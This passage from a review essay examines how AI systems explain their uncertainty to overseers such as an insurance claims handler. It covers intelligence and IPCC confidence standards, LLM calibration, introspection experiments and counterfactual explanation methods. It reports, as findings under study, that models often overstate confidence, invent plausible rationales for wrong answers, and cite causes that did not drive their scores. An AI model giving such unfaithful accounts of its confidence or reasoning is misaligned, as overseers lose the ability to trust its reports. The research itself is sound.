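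An overseer could make the same mistake with a true explanation of the system's uncertainty. Suppose the system gives a score of 60% because of the tenant's email, and the handler thinks a complaint about damp is trivial. She may dismiss a well-founded doubt that she would have acted on if she had seen only the score. The opposite danger is that a fluent explanation will persuade her to accept too much.

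Experience might reduce the effect. Dobolyi found much smaller differences when the same observers saw several kinds of reason, as people who read explanations all day would. AI assistance is less reliable at reducing it. In a study of 1,010 people described in Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*, it removed the effect only among participants who considered the AI very useful.

### Rules that require a basis for confidence

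Some institutions already require their experts to give reasons for their uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts' reports should "indicate and explain the basis for the uncertainties associated with major analytic judgments". They should note causes such as scarce or outdated information, explain how far a judgment depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, identify developments that would change the level of uncertainty. The message about the tenant's email nearly meets this standard, because it includes a note that knowing the cause of the damp would settle the matter.

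The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. Likelihood words have fixed ranges. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%. Analysts can also state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", but must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood.

The National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) reviewed how the agencies had used these confidence levels up to April 2019. It found that the directive had never defined the levels and that agencies used different criteria for them. Senior readers had complained of confusion when reports put likelihood and confidence in one sentence, and the 2015 ban on doing so didn't end the confusion. NIU gives the invented example of an analyst who judges, with low confidence, that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour. This makes no sense, because weak evidence should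 already have lowered the likelihood. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. After years of revised guidance, nobody had shown that the levels conveyed uncertainty accurately.

NIU criticizes the labels much more than the written explanations behind them. The review relies on official documents and readers' comments, and includes no experiment on whether the explanations lead to better decisions.

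The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a similar rule in its 2010 guidance for authors. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They can then use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, and they should describe in the chapter how they judged the evidence and agreement. A reader who sees "medium confidence" beside "limited evidence, high agreement" can tell that the sources agree but are few or weak. Dodson and Dobolyi cite work by David Budescu and colleagues (2009) on the panel's reports as evidence that people misread words for probability more than numbers. That work helps in choosing between words and numbers, but it doesn't show whether readers benefit from the ratings of evidence and agreement.

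### What carries over to AI advisers

The confidence people express depends on more than what they know. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that speakers hedge more when talking to a manager or teacher and when the consequences are serious, and that they overstate their confidence to persuade. Listeners watch for signs that a speaker is unreliable. Confident speakers lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful.

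A language model's stated confidence has different influences from a human adviser's, including its training data, the conversation so far and training for helpfulness. Users can't judge the reasoning process or intention behind a reply, and if they are asking because they don't know the subject, they can't easily judge the reply either. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors as high as 44%. An overseer who reads a model's "fairly sure" as she would a colleague's may allow for politeness or caution that isn't there.

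The arithmetic of Bahrami's pairs should also apply to a handler and a system, because it doesn't depend on who the adviser is. If the two differ greatly in sensitivity and the handler gives their confidence equal weight, she will do worse than the better of the two would alone. The assumption that both use the same scale is harder to satisfy, because two people can adjust their language to each other, but the handler has to do all the adjusting when the system gives a fixed score.

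The printed arguments in Trouche and colleagues' experiments are quite similar to text from an AI, since readers had only a stranger's words to go on, and a sound proof can be checked equally well whoever wrote it. People's resistance to bad arguments is less certain to carry over to AI. The wrong arguments in those experiments came from ordinary people who had misunderstood the puzzle. Trouche and colleagues expect someone who is right to have better arguments than someone who is wrong, but a language model can argue fluently for either side. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, raters became less accurate when they saw an AI's reasoning for a wrong judgment.

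The eyewitness effect could also appear with AI, because a handler with the file open can inspect a cited document just as observers inspected the suspect's nose. People can be wrong about why they feel sure, but a witness who cites a nose has at least seen a face. With AI, the handler also has to consider that a model citing the January email may have given it no weight when it produced its score.

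## What language models can report about their own uncertainty

For a message such as "Covered, but two documents conflict" to be true, the system must meet four conditions. It needs an internal signal that differs between its right answers and its wrong ones. Its wording has to express as much doubt as that signal indicates. It needs access to whatever caused the signal, or it may attribute its doubt to the tenant's email when the cause was something else. Finally, it has to select, from everything that affected its confidence, the part that this overseer can use.

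A score that engineers read from token probabilities requires only a signal of the model's uncertainty. A hedge, or a number that the model writes itself, also requires wording that matches the signal. An explanation of uncertainty requires both, and the model must also have access to the causes of its uncertainty and select which ones to report. Language models have a moderately good signal, and training can improve their wording a lot. Researchers disagree about whether models have access to the causes, and they have hardly measured how well models select among them.

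### A signal that tracks error

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions. Most of the AUC values were between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues' method, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

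A model with those values can't filter out most of its errors without also withholding many of its right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets 25% of answers wrong. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. That share is about 28% at an AUC of 0.85 and becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. An insurer that used the model with an AUC of 0.71 to classify claims, and wanted the same reduction in errors, would have to send more than half of the correctly classified claims for checking.

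Many of the models in that review date from 2023 and 2024. A newer test, *VIALS* (2026), had nine models interpret visual material from the life sciences and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. For seven of the models, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than lower-rated answers. The other two gave too few low ratings for a reliable comparison.

Steyvers and Peters compare this record with psychologists' findings about people. On the same tasks, people and models both tend to be overconfident, and their confidence can be about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The source of that confidence may also be similar. In Asher Koriat's theory, people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with each other, and engineers measure something close to this when they ask a model the same question ten times. Training can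 improve metacognition in both people and models. However, human confidence seems to rest on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the thinking that produced the answer, and Steyvers and Peters suspect that models may not form one unless prompted to. They also report that token probabilities consistently separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does, so models seem to represent more about their own reliability than they express.

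This leaves open whether a stated "80%" is related to the model's internal state. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) investigated this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using the company's open model Gemma 3 27B. They found that the model stores information about its confidence at the line break just after its answer and retrieves it when it writes the rating. In the most telling experiment, they copied the internal state at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying between two high-confidence questions had no such effect. The stored state also accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities couldn't explain, so the model appears to evaluate the answer instead of just reading off those probabilities.

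Kumaran and colleagues mostly told the model not to reason before rating itself, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute. The model's self-rating was also no better than the others in this section, with an AUC of 0.71. Stated confidence does seem to be linked to what models do next, but only weakly. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models with misleading evidence. In six of them, lower stated confidence correlated with a greater tendency to follow that evidence, but the correlations were only about 0.16 to 0.23 in size.

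### Wording that matches the signal

A model that is unsure whether it knows an answer can guess or decline. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses 60% of the time and the second 5%, so the first gives 24 wrong answers and the second gives two. Yona and colleagues compare results from a test of short factual questions, on which most leading models rarely declined and made many errors. The models that declined more often made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers.

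A model that often guesses may still have a good signal of its own uncertainty. It may be guessing because its training rewarded answering.

Yona and colleagues argue for a third option, which is to answer and express the doubt. Their goal, which they call faithful uncertainty, is for the doubt the model's words convey (linguistic uncertainty) to match the model's own doubt about what it is asserting (intrinsic uncertainty). When intrinsic uncertainty is high, the model is likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. "I'm confident" should therefore mean that the model would probably repeat its answer.

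Faithful uncertainty requires the confidence a model expresses to match its internal state on each answer, while calibration only has to hold across many answers. A system that puts 70% on everything can be calibrated, but it isn't faithful if some of its answers never change when the question is repeated and others change every time. Yona and colleagues think faithful uncertainty is achievable because the model only has to match its words to its own state, which is easier than determining whether that state matches the world.

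A faithful report shows an overseer only how consistent the model's answers are. If an insurer ran the same claim file through the model ten times and got "covered" every time, a faithful report would be confident, even if the policy excludes the claim. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. Faithfulness also covers only the amount of doubt, so a model could report that amount exactly and still give a false reason for it.

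Current models usually sound too sure. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that developers train models on the preferences of human raters, who tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty. Models can also sound too unsure. In a case described in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 repeatedly gave the same correct answer to a question about how to make oneself sneeze, but hedged with phrases such as "not completely confident".

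Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, might be expected to do better, since they have room to express doubt as it arises. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on seven models and five datasets covering olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science, expert questions from many fields, law and multi-step puzzles. They split each chain into steps and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate how decisive each step sounded on a scale from 0 to 1. They then estimated the model's internal confidence in the step and scored the match as

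F = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

A step that sounds 0.9 sure when the internal confidence is 0.6 therefore scores 0.7. The overall score averages these scores over the range of confidence the model uses.

Internal confidence is hard to measure, so Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways. The first combines token probabilities with the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) and includes uncertainty from earlier steps. The second uses only the token probabilities within the step. For the third, they restarted the model ten times from just before a step and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. The table shows the average match for two of the models, and the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence across steps, averaged over models and tasks.

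| Estimate of internal confidence | Match, DeepSeek-R1-8B | Match, QwQ-32B | Correlation with decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Repeated continuations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The estimates differ for the same reasoning, and even the ranking of the two models depends on which estimate is used. The smaller model is ahead on hidden states and token probabilities but slightly behind on repeated continuations. Some of the difference in the match scores could come from how Gani and colleagues scaled each estimate, but the rank correlations, which don't depend on scale, differ even more. The weakest correlation is with repeated continuations, the estimate closest to Yona and colleagues' definition. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single uncertainty signal that they could put into words. If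 so, whether a hedge is faithful depends partly on which signal it is compared with.

They also found that training a model to reason at length can make its wording match its confidence less well. They compared ordinary versions of two small models with versions that other researchers had trained on long chains of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after this training, while its internal confidence hardly changed on the hidden-state estimate (0.91 and 0.93) and fell much less on token probabilities (0.91 to 0.82). Averaged over those two estimates, the match between decisiveness and confidence fell from about 0.87 to 0.66. The trained model wrote ten times as much text, full of hesitation that didn't correspond to greater doubt. An overseer who reads "wait, let me check that" as a sign of uncertainty would often be wrong.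 Prompts that ask for faithful wording, which had helped ordinary models, made almost no difference to reasoning models. All seven models tested were open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

Training models directly to match their stated confidence to their internal confidence works much better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models attach a confidence score to every sentence they wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same question, and training makes the better ones more likely. In this study, answers counted as better mainly when their scores matched the model's internal confidence, which Liu and colleagues estimated from repeated answers.

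The new ingredient is that the model also has to predict how well its scores match. Suppose three of the five scores in an answer are close to the internal confidence, a true match of 0.6, and the model predicts 0.9. Its self-judgment gets

Z = 1 − (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.91.

If the answer's match is above average for its group, training multiplies that part of its reward advantage by 1 + Z, which is 1.91 in this case. The multiplier ranges from 1 for the worst possible prediction to 2 for a perfect one. Poor answers get no bonus, so the model can't gain reward by correctly predicting that its scores are bad.

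| Faithfulness, average of ten datasets | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The training used 2,000 questions from one general-knowledge dataset, and the gains carried over to mathematics and other subjects. The feedback was essential for Qwen, while Llama got most of its improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning. Both models also became better at predicting their own match, and their accuracy rose, slightly for one and clearly for the other. With a prompt designed to help, the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 for faithfulness and GPT-5 scored 0.61. Gemini and GPT-5 still answered more questions correctly (78% and 69%, against 41% for the trained Llama and 57% for the trained Qwen), so a handler might reasonably prefer them.

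Liu and colleagues used repeated answers to estimate internal confidence in both training and testing. Gani and colleagues' estimates diverged so much that a model trained to match one of them may not match the others. Liu and colleagues also trained the models to report how unsure they were, but the reward did not depend on the reasons for that uncertainty.

### Access to what caused the signal

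Even a hedge that exactly matches the model's uncertainty can give the handler nothing to check. Yona and colleagues recognise this and list tracing confidence to its source as an open problem. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) lists ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and the randomness with which a model picks its next word as causes of uncertainty. An overseer could not resolve the last of these by seeking more information. Engineers can look for these causes from outside the model, but researchers disagree about whether a model can report them itself.

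Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model has no access to the processes that generate its outputs, and that it produces explanations the same way it produces answers, by predicting text. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision being explained. Because models tend to agree with users and invent things, they can produce a coherent rationale for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

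Their first argument is incomplete, because an explanation can come from the same machinery as the answer and still draw on internal states left over from it, as Kumaran and colleagues' experiment shows for the stated level of confidence. Whether models also do this when they report causes has to be tested. That is difficult because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a model's output can change from one run to the next, or because someone removed a comma. If the insurer deleted the tenant's email and the score changed, it would have to compare that change with the effect of harmless edits before attributing it to the email.

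Much of the experimental work tests whether models have privileged access to their own internal states. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) explains that a model with such access should describe its internal state better than another model given the same prompt and output. Felix Binder and colleagues reported such an advantage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the two models might differ in ways that favour self-prediction. When its experiments controlled for how similar the models were, a model's judgments about grammar and other features of language matched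 its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic altered a model's internal state and asked the model about it. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that the word produced in a Claude model and subtracted the average pattern for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activity while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, and injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

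So a report can depend on an internal state that the model couldn't have inferred from its input or its own earlier words. Lindsey acknowledges that the model usually failed, that the set-up was artificial, and that the model often added details about what the thought felt like that nobody could verify. Explanations of uncertainty that were true a fifth of the time would do a claims handler more harm than good. The comparison is loose, though, because a doubt that arises naturally may be easier or harder to report than an injected word.

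*Latent Introspection* (2026) later found the effect in an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and better prompts greatly improved detection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also reproduced it in open models in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, but they doubt that it shows introspection. In Lindsey's experiment, a model that detected only that something was odd would have given the same yes-or-no answers as one that detected the injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injected thoughts there too. When the possible answers included a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

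Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude. They conclude that nobody has established that models can introspect, which leaves open whether they can. A general alarm could still help an overseer by prompting her to examine a claim more closely, as a low score does, but it wouldn't show her where to look.

They found a simpler problem with another group of experiments, in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. A basic classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models. In one case, the labels described how strongly a model held to a fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. The classifier matched the model's accuracy from just two names, such as "France" and "Rome". Models can therefore appear to examine their internal states when they are using clues in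 the text. The same could happen with the January email, because a model may have learned that conflicting documents usually go with doubt, and cite the conflict whether or not it affected the score.

The best evidence that models can sometimes report real causes comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau's *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly chosen weights for five features of a product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The models saw only which product each character preferred, not the weights. Atkinson and colleagues then asked the models, in a separate conversation, to state the weights. Because the weights were random, the models could not work them out from common sense.

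The largest model learned to make good choices before it learned to report the weights behind them. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with the implied ones. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. The smaller models also learned to choose well, but they never learned to report their weights accurately, and two of them ended up stating weights that correlated negatively with those implied by their choices.

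Atkinson and colleagues traced the difference to where the model stored the preferences. The later version stored them in earlier layers of the network, where the parts that produce descriptions could presumably reach them. Restricting training to the first 10 to 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers made its reports much better. The researchers also measured the overlap between the parts of the network that mattered for choosing and those that mattered for reporting. Across 32 pairs of models, it averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This counts against Herrewijnen and colleagues' blanket denial, but good and bad reporters made similar choices, so good performance is not a reason to trust a model's reports. The findings also concern lasting preferences instilled by training, and reporting what lowered confidence in one particular claim may be harder.

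*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) comes closer to testing what models can report about single decisions. Freedman and Toni had four families of language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products that differed on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. They used each model's past choices to fit a simple statistical model of how much weight it gave each attribute. The statistical model predicted new choices 80% of the time, but the attribute the language model named matched the most influential one in the statistical model only 61% of the time. Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning.

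Some of that shortfall comes from the measure itself, because in the one case in five where the statistical model predicted the wrong choice, its top attribute favoured the option the language model had rejected. Still, the stated reasons were far from reliable, even in a task with only four candidates. All the stated reasons were reasons for a choice, so they correspond to verdict explanations.

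Models' explanations of their mistakes are no more reliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models the question in its title, then gave them the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations and named the stereotype behind its errors most fluently. In separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

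Few experiments ask models directly why they are unsure. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced one such experiment, ConfuseBench, in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*. It has 650 questions that a model can't answer well as they stand, because a document is missing, the question is ambiguous or the problem is too hard. The model has to choose between searching for documents, asking the user and reasoning step by step, and its choice shows which cause it identified.

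The best of six models, Qwen2.5-72B, chose the correct cause of its uncertainty 55% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. Always choosing ambiguity would score 38%, and Llama 3 70B chose it almost every time. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions, but only 12% of those with a missing document and 2% of those beyond its ability. In one example, a user asked for the best yoga class in New York, but the system had retrieved documents about London. A model might then ask whether the user meant London. Similarly, the claims handler could be told that the file is unclear and spend an afternoon on phone calls, when the system had failed to follow the policy's wording. These models are about two years old, and newer ones may diagnose themselves better, but the bias is worrying because it attributes the system's failures to the case.

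### Selecting what the overseer can use

Even a model that could identify every cause of its uncertainty would have to leave most of them out of its explanation. Which causes it should include depends on what the overseer already knows and what she can act on. Steyvers and Peters report that when models interpret uncertain statements, they are worse than people at separating the speaker's beliefs from their own. A model with that weakness may overlook that the handler already knows the tenant's email is fake, or hasn't heard that the policy has changed.

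Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations partly by whether they are actionable, meaning that they help someone make a better decision. The problem of access remains, because in their view nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They suggest using language models to translate the findings of other methods into terms that suit the reader. The model may drop a cause or invent one in the process, and its technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson to accept an error that a doctor would notice.

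Most measurements of this capacity concern style. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues had another model turn confidence scores into hedges suited to a given audience. Human judges compared the results with those of an earlier method and preferred them in 96% of comparisons of how well they fitted the context. They were judging how the uncertainty was phrased, not whether reasons for it were useful. In ConfuseBench, weaker models were poor at naming the cause of their uncertainty but scored not far below GPT-4o when they had to write a follow-up question. A model may therefore be able to ask its overseer a useful question even when it misidentifies why it is uncertain.

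## Methods that trace uncertainty to its causes

A model's own account of its doubt may be wrong, so some researchers compute the reasons without relying on it. They measure how the model's uncertainty changes when its inputs change, or they separately measure the parts of a system that can go wrong. Most of this work concerns models with a fixed list of inputs, called features, such as a borrower's age and income or the pixels of a small image. A claims file full of letters has no such list, so suppose the insurer also has a simpler model that predicts whether a claim is valid from a table of facts such as the ages of the house and boiler and the number of earlier claims.

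### Sensitivity analysis

The oldest approach is to measure how much a small change in each feature would change the uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) did this in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, using networks that keep a range of plausible values for each learned weight rather than a single value. Their networks also had an extra random input representing whatever the data left out.

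This design makes it possible to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues drew 200 sets of weights and ran the network 200 times with each set, varying only the random input. Differences between the average predictions of the sets are epistemic, since more data would narrow the range of plausible weights. The spread that remains within a single set is aleatoric. The two add up:

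total variance = variance of the averages + average of the variances.

For example, if half the sets give an average prediction of 4 and half give 6, and predictions within each set have a variance of 3, the epistemic part is 1, the aleatoric part is 3 and the total is 4.

The sensitivity to feature *i* is then the average size of a derivative over *N* test cases,

Iᵢ = (1/N) Σ |∂u/∂xᵢ|,

where *u* is the square root of either part. Depeweg and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with known causes, generated by

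y = 7 sin(x₁) + 3 |cos(x₂/2)| ε,

where ε is random noise. The first feature sets the shape of the curve, and the second only controls how noisy it is. The analysis correctly traced the epistemic uncertainty to x₁ and the aleatoric uncertainty to x₂.

In a dataset on naval gas turbines, two features, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, had the same value in every record. The network therefore learned no effect of either on its predictions, and an explanation of those predictions would have left both out. But its epistemic uncertainty was highly sensitive to both, because the training data contained no other values for them. Depeweg and colleagues recommend monitoring such features. For features with high aleatoric sensitivity, they suggest looking for related measurements that the data lack.

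These averages describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, but an overseer needs to know about one case. An overseer can take the derivative at a single input, but Antorán and colleagues show why the result can be misleading. A derivative describes only a tiny change, and uncertainty may rise and fall in complicated ways over larger ones. Sensitivity analysis also treats every feature in isolation, so following the derivatives can lead to inputs that never occur. In the insurer's table, the derivatives might point towards a newer house and an older boiler, and following both could lead to a five-year-old house with a 40-year-old boiler. The problem gets worse with more features. When Antorán and colleagues started from an ambiguous handwritten digit and followed the gradient (the list of all the derivatives), they got an image that the network was confident about but that looked like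 noise, so it couldn't show anyone what was wrong with the digit.

### Searching among realistic inputs

Antorán's method avoids such inputs by searching using a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model. Its encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an input. Because the decoder has learned from real data, the inputs it produces tend to be realistic.

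1. Encode the uncertain input x₀ as a latent code z.
2. Decode z into an input x(z), and measure how uncertain the predictor is about it.
3. Add a penalty for the distance between x(z) and x₀.
4. Adjust z slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the total has almost stopped falling, or after 35 rounds, and decode the final code.

In symbols, the method minimises

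L(z) = H(y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀).

H is the predictor's uncertainty, measured by entropy when it chooses among classes and by standard deviation when it predicts a number. The distance d is mainly the sum of the absolute changes in the features, multiplied by a weight that keeps the two terms similar in size. Suppose the original input has an entropy of 0.90. One candidate lowers this to 0.20 at a weighted distance of 0.30, for a total of 0.50. Another lowers it to 0.05 at a weighted distance of 0.80, for a total of 0.85. The first is the better explanation because its total is lower, although it leaves more uncertainty.

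The explanation is the difference between the final input and the original. A decoder never reproduces an input perfectly, so in tabular data Antorán and colleagues highlight a numerical feature only if it has changed by at least 15 percentile points. They highlight any categorical feature that has changed.

That precaution isn't always enough. In a test on handwritten digits, encoding and decoding an uncertain digit with a small autoencoder made the predictor much more confident before any search had begun. The explanations then highlighted details that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, whether or not those details had caused the uncertainty. Larger autoencoders produced explanations with fewer unnecessary changes. A weak autoencoder can therefore produce a wrong explanation even if the predictor is sound.

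One uncertain input can also have several good explanations. *δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) looks for them by starting the search from many places and keeping it within a fixed distance of the input's original latent code. For an ambiguous 7, this can produce both a clear 7 and a clear 9, which shows a person the two competing readings. Many of the explanations in such a set turned out to be near-duplicates, so the follow-up paper *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) added a reward for variety. It also introduced a global version, which learns one shift in the latent code that turns a whole group of uncertain inputs into certain ones. This version is much faster than a separate search for each input, and it suits auditing the model more than deciding a single case.

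### A test against a source of known uncertainty

It is hard to check whether an explanation has found the real cause of uncertainty, because nobody knows the true uncertainty of a real loan application. Antorán and colleagues therefore trained a generative model on a real dataset and treated that model as the truth. They drew artificial data from it, trained a predictor on those data, and generated explanations for new inputs about which the predictor was uncertain. Each explanation was a changed version of the input. Finally, they used the generative model to calculate how uncertain the outcome really was for each changed input.

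An explanation that only exploits a quirk of the predictor fails this test, because the quirk doesn't exist in the simulated world. For aleatoric uncertainty, Antorán and colleagues measured how much the true uncertainty fell. Epistemic uncertainty belongs to the predictor and has no true value in the simulation, so they measured how much the predictor's error fell instead.

They compared their method with a single step along the gradient and with a masking method, which hides some features and replaces them with a generative model's predictions based on the others. The score combines the remaining uncertainty with the distance moved, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). An explanation that changes nothing would score 0.71. Each cell gives the score for epistemic uncertainty, then aleatoric.

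| Dataset (number of features) | Gradient step | Masking | Antorán's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' performance (4) | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.36 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.64 |
| Reoffending (7) | 0.71 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.31 | 0.71 / 0.18 |
| Wine quality (11) | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.14 |
| Credit (23) | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.29 |
| Handwritten digits (784) | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.27 |

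Antorán's method was best in four of the ten comparisons and masking in another four. The gradient step was best in one, and in seven it was little or no better than changing nothing. None of the three methods helped with epistemic uncertainty about reoffending. Antorán's method had its clearest advantage on images, and Antorán and colleagues suggest that searching among latent codes works better for complex data. For a table of ten or twenty features, such as the insurer's, the results don't clearly favour Antorán's method over masking.

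A second comparison scored the methods on how realistic their inputs were instead of how small their changes were. Antorán and colleagues write that their method won eight of the ten tasks, but their table shows six wins and a tie. The autoencoder is there to keep inputs realistic, so a stronger result here is unsurprising. The simulated data also came from a model similar to the generative models that both this method and masking rely on, and the two might do less well on messier data. However, Antorán and colleagues got similar results in a similar experiment on real data, and they also tested the explanations on people.

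### Changing the confidence but keeping the verdict

The example of the ambiguous 7 that becomes a clear 9 raises a problem. An overseer who asks why the system is only 60% sure that a claim is covered may not want to hear about a different claim that is certainly excluded. Antorán's objective has an optional term that discourages a change of prediction, but the main experiments left it out. Le and colleagues make an unchanged verdict a strict condition. The user names a level of confidence, T, and the method looks for the input x′ that minimises

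‖x − x′‖ + |U(x′) − T|,

where U is the confidence score. The first term is the distance from the original input x, with each feature measured relative to its typical spread in the data. The second keeps the new confidence close to T. There are two conditions. The confidence has to end up on the far side of T from where it started, and the predicted class has to stay the same.

An invented model uses only weekly working hours to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its log-odds are −2 + 0.1 × hours, so a person who works 34 hours has log-odds of 1.4, or a probability of 0.80. The confidence score is the margin, which is the probability of the predicted class minus that of the other, here 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A sceptical user asks why the margin is 0.60 and not below 0.20. The table assumes that the typical spread of working hours is five hours, so a change of ten hours is a distance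 of 2.

| Hours | Probability of more than $50,000 | Margin | Verdict | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (original) | 0.80 | 0.60 | More | |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.20 | More | 2.0 |
| 22 | 0.55 | 0.10 | More | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Less | Not allowed |

The method would choose 24 hours, where the exact margin is 0.197, just under the threshold. The explanation would read, "The margin would have been below 0.20 if this person had worked 24 hours a week instead of 34." At 16 hours the margin is the same, but the model predicts the opposite verdict with mild confidence.

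In an example with more features from Le and colleagues, a model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker with a 12-hour week earns less than $50,000. Changing the occupation to a skilled specialty lowers confidence to 42.1%, and changing it to manager lowers it to 30.1%, while the prediction stays the same. In a two-class problem with the usual cut-off, the probability of the predicted class can't fall below 50%, so these scores must be on another scale, such as the margin. Le and colleagues also plot confidence across the whole range of one feature. The graph makes it easy to see where confidence is highest and lowest, but unlike a written counterfactual, it can't show the effect of changing two features together. They tested both the graph and the written counterfactuals with users.

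The formula needs no generative model, which makes it simpler than Antorán's method, but it does not favour realistic combinations of features. For example, it can produce a manager who works 12 hours a week, a combination that may be very unusual.

### Dividing the uncertainty among features

A method can also give each feature a share of the uncertainty. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) does this with Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. A feature's share is the change in entropy when the model receives that feature's value, averaged over every order in which the model could receive the features.

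Returning to the claims file, imagine that the insurer can measure the system's entropy with and without each of two documents.

| What the system sees | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Neither document | 1.05 |
| Plumber's invoice only | 0.35 |
| Tenant's email only | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.90 |

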